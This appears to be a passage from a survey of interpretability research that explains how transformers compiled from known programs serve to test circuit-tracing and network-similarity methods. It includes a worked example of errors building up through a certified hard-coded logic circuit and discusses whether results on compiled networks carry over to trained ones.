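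The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Six hand-written programs solve it, four by sorting the list and two by counting. Each program was converted into a transformer, and each transformer into 100 trained variants with different layouts and weights. The method compares the hidden values of these variants. It scores a pair of programs 1 if their networks are as similar across the two programs as within each one, and 0 if the two groups can always be told apart. Networks with the same program scored high. Pairs of different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting and a counting program averaged 0.01.

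After checking the method on this known case, the study moved on to ordinary language models, which had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Circuit tracing had already suggested that the GPT-2 models use one mechanism and the Pythia models another. The method's results agreed, with average scores of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This confirmation isn't fully independent, because the study created variants of each model by altering only parts that the same circuit-tracing work had found unimportant.

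A network can also contain a hard-coded part next to learned ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest this as a possible use for certified networks, and one WeightBench task is to move a working logic circuit into a language model. The hard-coded part can be certified, but only for the inputs it was designed for. Suppose an AND gate computes ReLU(a + b − 1), and a learned layer supplies 0.9 for both inputs instead of 1. The gate returns 0.8. Two values of 0.8 give 0.6 at the next gate, then 0.2, then 0, so a true value becomes false after four levels.

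A designer can put a converter between the learned layer and the written part. The formula ReLU(2a − 0.5) − ReLU(2a − 1.5) turns every value up to 0.25 into 0 and every value from 0.75 into 1. The certificate then covers all inputs outside the gap between 0.25 and 0.75. Somebody would still have to prove that the learned layer never produces a value inside the gap, which brings back the difficulties of verifying learned weights. Further training that changes the written part would also invalidate its certificate.

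### What tests on compiled networks can show

Tests on networks with a known program have exposed weaknesses, such as connections that even the best automated tracing methods missed. Nobody could have measured those misses on an ordinary learned network. Work by Huang and colleagues also gives some reason to think that the results carry over to learned networks. The programs they recovered from trained transformers resemble what people write in RASP, and include a text-copying method that other researchers had predicted.

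The main objection is that a method can succeed on compiled networks for reasons that don't apply elsewhere, such as zeros that reveal which units belong together. In WEBench, for example, all five commercial models solved every written-weight instance in the comparison, but their scores on the 15 photograph instances ranged from 1 to 14. Tests on written weights alone would have ranked them equally. Goworek and colleagues suggest using model-written networks as test cases, but say that the networks' relevance to ordinary trained networks "would still need to be established".

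A method that fails on a compiled network may also still work on learned ones. If a network's units always switch fully on or off, tiny changes may have no effect. A tracing method that relies on gradients could then miss units that matter, even if it works on smoother learned networks.

Retraining the compiled networks removes the zeros and whole numbers, which answers part of the objection. But the researchers still choose the program and force the network to keep it, so the result may not resemble what training alone would have produced. The technique also fails for many programs, as Tan and colleagues found when they tried to extend InterpBench, so the collection is skewed towards programs that are easy to train into a network.

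Networks like those of Huang and colleagues could serve as a third kind of test case, since training produced both the weights and the program. However, their programs would be less reliable for checking a tracing method's results. A program that agrees with its network on 90 per cent of inputs may be wrong about the mechanism on the rest, and a tracing method that disagrees with it might be right.
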